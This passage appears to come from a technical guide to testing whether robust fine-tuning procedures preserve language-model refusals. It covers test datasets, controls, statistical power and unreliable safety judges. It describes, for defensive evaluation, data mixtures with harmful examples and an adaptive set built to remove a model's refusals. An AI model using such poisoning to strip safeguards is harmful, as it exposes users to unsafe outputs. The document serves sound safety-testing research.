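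Per-example clipping fits this second approach. Under plain gradient descent, T steps with learning rate η and threshold C move the parameters by at most ηCT, so r can be set to ηCT. But whole-batch clipping with the same threshold gives the same r, and a lower learning rate gives a smaller one, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer per-example clipping.

All of these results are upper bounds on the gaps, so they don't prove that a gain in capability must reduce safety, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The experiments used Orca's general instructions in place of safety data and measured losses rather than refusals. Limiting the distance kept the alignment loss low, but the model learnt less of the task than it did with the added safety term.

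### Datasets for the test

A practical test can use five kinds of training data. The sizes below suit a dataset of 5,000 examples.

| Data | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 examples of the real task | Whether the procedure helps in normal use |
| Small random sets | Several random draws of 100 ordinary examples | Whether it helps without any added outliers |
| Outlier mixture | 4,950 ordinary examples and 50 harmless-looking but damaging ones | Whether it limits a few unusual examples |
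| Harmful mixture | 4,750 ordinary examples and 250 openly harmful ones | Whether it handles accidental contamination |
| Adaptive mixture | Ordinary examples and others chosen to defeat the procedure | Whether it withstands a deliberate attempt |

The small random sets also help to interpret the outlier result. If a robust procedure protects refusals equally well on the random sets and the outlier mixture, it is probably slowing training rather than finding outliers.

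When Guan and colleagues trained on selected Dolly examples alone, harm peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then declined as they added more. Fifty is therefore a reasonable number to include in the mixture, though these examples may do less damage when diluted by other data. Choosing the outliers by gradient length favours clipping, which also depends on gradient length, so a second version of the test should use He and colleagues' ranking by gradient direction.

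The adaptive test produces data designed to remove refusals, so only a safety team should run it, on isolated models. The team should know the procedure and its settings, fix the number of attempts in advance, and report the most damaging attempt as well as the average. It should not release the data or the resulting models.

### Controls

Each robust procedure needs several comparisons, because there are simpler explanations for a fall in the ASR.

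| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | How much safety there is to preserve |
| Lower learning rate | Whether the model has only moved less |
| Whole-batch clipping | Whether limiting the step is enough, without limiting single examples |
| Random dropping of the same share of data | Whether it matters which examples the procedure drops |
| Added safety examples | Whether a cheap safety reference works better |

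The learning rate needs the most careful tuning, since Kim and colleagues removed most of the safety loss on Dolly by tuning ordinary training settings. Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts. The number of training steps should also stay fixed when examples are dropped at random, because Fraser and colleagues warn that changing the dataset size otherwise changes the amount of training.

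The result of the comparison can depend on which safety examples are used. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, adding 1% safety examples each time. The average attack success rate was 59.23% when they chose the examples at random and 13.70% when they chose those that best filled gaps in the model's refusals. Random examples gave inconsistent results across three models and sometimes made safety worse. A simple improvement is to pair refusals with harmful requests that the aligned model currently answers, which worked better in their tests than using requests it already refused.

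The amount of safety data matters too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the share of safety examples during safety training helped refusals survive later fine-tuning but gradually lowered utility. A robust procedure that beats one arbitrary set of 50 refusals may therefore not beat a well-chosen set.

### Comparing models that have learnt the same amount

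Suppose that during ordinary training the attack success rate (ASR) is 20% when task accuracy reaches 60%, and 45% at the end, when accuracy reaches 70%. A robust procedure finishes at 60% accuracy with an ASR of 22%. At equal accuracy, it is slightly worse than stopping ordinary training early. Comparing only the final models would suggest that it had halved the damage.

The same problem arises with the learning rate. In the DataRx experiments, raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ generally increased both task accuracy and safety loss. Similarly, Entesari and Fazlyab note that the few defences with less harm than theirs gave up task accuracy to get it, and in some cases were only about half as accurate.

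*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends first setting a capability goal on a task with checkable answers, then choosing training settings that meet it. Two well-known defences, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, show why this is necessary. They were originally tested with different trained layers, learning rates and numbers of epochs, so their published safety figures are of little use for judging which method is better.

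The tester can save checkpoints throughout each run and plot ASR against task accuracy. The main comparison is of ASR at the accuracy the user needs. A procedure that never reaches that accuracy has failed, even if its ASR is low. For tasks without checkable answers, loss on held-out examples can replace accuracy. The tester should also compare general ability and the refusal rate on harmless requests, because two models with equal task scores can differ on both.

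Comparing attack success rates (ASR) at matched task accuracy requires a large task test set. In the example, ASR rises by 2.5 points for each point of accuracy. With 500 test questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 2.1 points, which alone gives the matched ASR a standard error of about 5 points.

### How many harmful requests are enough?

If a model answers a share p of n harmful requests unsafely, the standard error of its ASR is

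√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 330 requests in HEx-PHI and an ASR near 50%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends 5.4 points either way. The difference between two independent rates has a standard error of 3.9 points. The true difference must be about 11 points, or 2.8 times its standard error, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level.

Testing both models on the same requests and comparing them request by request is more sensitive than treating their unsafe-answer rates as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose ordinary training gives 165 unsafe answers and robust training gives 145. On 40 requests only the ordinary model is unsafe, and on 20 only the robust model is. The difference is 6.1 percentage points, with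 a standard error of 3.9 points if we treat the rates as independent and 2.3 points if we pair them. The difference is statistically significant only in the paired test. With this much disagreement between the models, the paired test would detect a true difference of about 6.5 points 80% of the time.

Sampling several answers to each request reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in comparisons of two models, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was typically 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

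Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Testers should use the settings that users will have.

HEx-PHI's requests also come in eleven categories of 30, and answers within a category may be correlated. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about other kinds of harm too has to account for that correlation. By Miller's formula, a correlation of just 0.05 would raise the standard error of one model's ASR from 2.8 to 4.3 points. The paired test needs the same adjustment, applied to the differences.

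### Repeating the training

Testing on more requests can't remove the randomness in training. The widest range across Fraser and colleagues' five seeds was 9 points. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so that range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between runs. The table is based on this estimate and ignores uncertainty from the choice of requests.

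| Runs per method | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12 points |
| 5 | 8 points |
| 10 | 5 points |

Since this was the worst case, other models may need fewer runs, but one run per method isn't enough to tell whether they do. Using the same seeds for both methods, so that the data comes in the same order, may help a little. To account for uncertainty from both the requests and the training runs, the tester can repeatedly resample both and recalculate the difference each time.

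Five runs of six methods on the four non-adaptive datasets come to 120 runs. It takes less compute to start with the ordinary data and the outlier mixture, then drop any procedure that does no better than a lower learning rate. Choosing one main comparison in advance also matters, because comparing a procedure with five controls on four datasets makes 20 tests, and about one would be significant by chance at the 5% level even if the procedure did nothing.

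*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two useful checks on the whole setup. For a null test, the tester compares two groups of ordinary training runs as if they used different methods. This comparison should rarely show a significant difference. For a positive control, the tester includes a change with a known effect, such as fine-tuning on openly harmful data, and confirms that the evaluation detects the effect.

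The same study sets equivalence bounds in advance, which is the right way to measure a loss of utility. Suppose a developer will accept a loss of up to 2 points in accuracy. If the measured loss is 0.5 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a gain of 1.9 to a loss of 2.9, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could still exceed 2 points. The developer needs more data before concluding that the loss is acceptable.

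### Judges that disagree

A judge's mistakes can matter as much as sampling noise. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 answers and got attack success rates (ASRs) from 1.9% to 7.7%. Raising the cut-off for a harmful answer from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale lowered the ASR from 4.6% to 1.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-labelled answers and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests.

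The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, with a rule-based judge, had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

If a judge makes the same mistakes across training methods, they mostly shrink real differences. For example, if it catches 85% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, true ASRs of 50% and 40% appear as 47.5% and 40%. Mistakes that depend on the training method are worse. Suppose robust training makes answers shorter, and the judge then catches only 65% of the unsafe ones while still wrongly flagging 10% of the safe ones. A robustly trained model with a true ASR of 50% would appear to have one of 37.5%, ten points lower than an equally harmful model trained the ordinary way.

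People should therefore label a sample of answers from each method without knowing which method produced them. They can concentrate on answers where the judges disagree. In the comparison of eight evaluators, the evaluators disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and these included 39 of the 48 that people had labelled as successful attacks. Labelling a small random sample of the remaining answers would help catch mistakes that all the judges share.

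The severity of harmful answers should be measured separately from the ASR, because a procedure could lower the ASR while the remaining harmful answers become more severe. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity of the hate speech the model produced when it did not refuse.

### What to do with the results

The comparisons in this table are at matched task accuracy. "Better" means the difference is larger than the combined uncertainty from requests and training runs.

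| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training barely raises the ASR, and the interval rules out a rise that matters | Keep ordinary training |
| The robust procedure is better than ordinary training but no better than a lower learning rate | Lower the learning rate |
| Per-example clipping is no better than whole-batch clipping | Use whole-batch clipping, if it is better than ordinary training |
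| Trimming is no better than random dropping | Do not trim |
| The procedure is better than every control on the outlier mixture, but not on ordinary data | Use it where a few bad examples are likely, and treat generic drift separately |
| The procedure is better than every control on ordinary data | Adopt it for this model and task, and repeat the test if either changes |
| Added safety examples work at least as well | Use them, and keep the robust procedure only if it improves on them |
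| The ASR falls, but accuracy on a rare topic falls beyond the agreed limit | Relax the threshold or exempt trusted examples of that topic, then test again |
| The procedure works on every dataset except the adaptive mixture | Use it only with trusted suppliers |
| The interval includes both a useful benefit and no benefit | Run more seeds before deciding |
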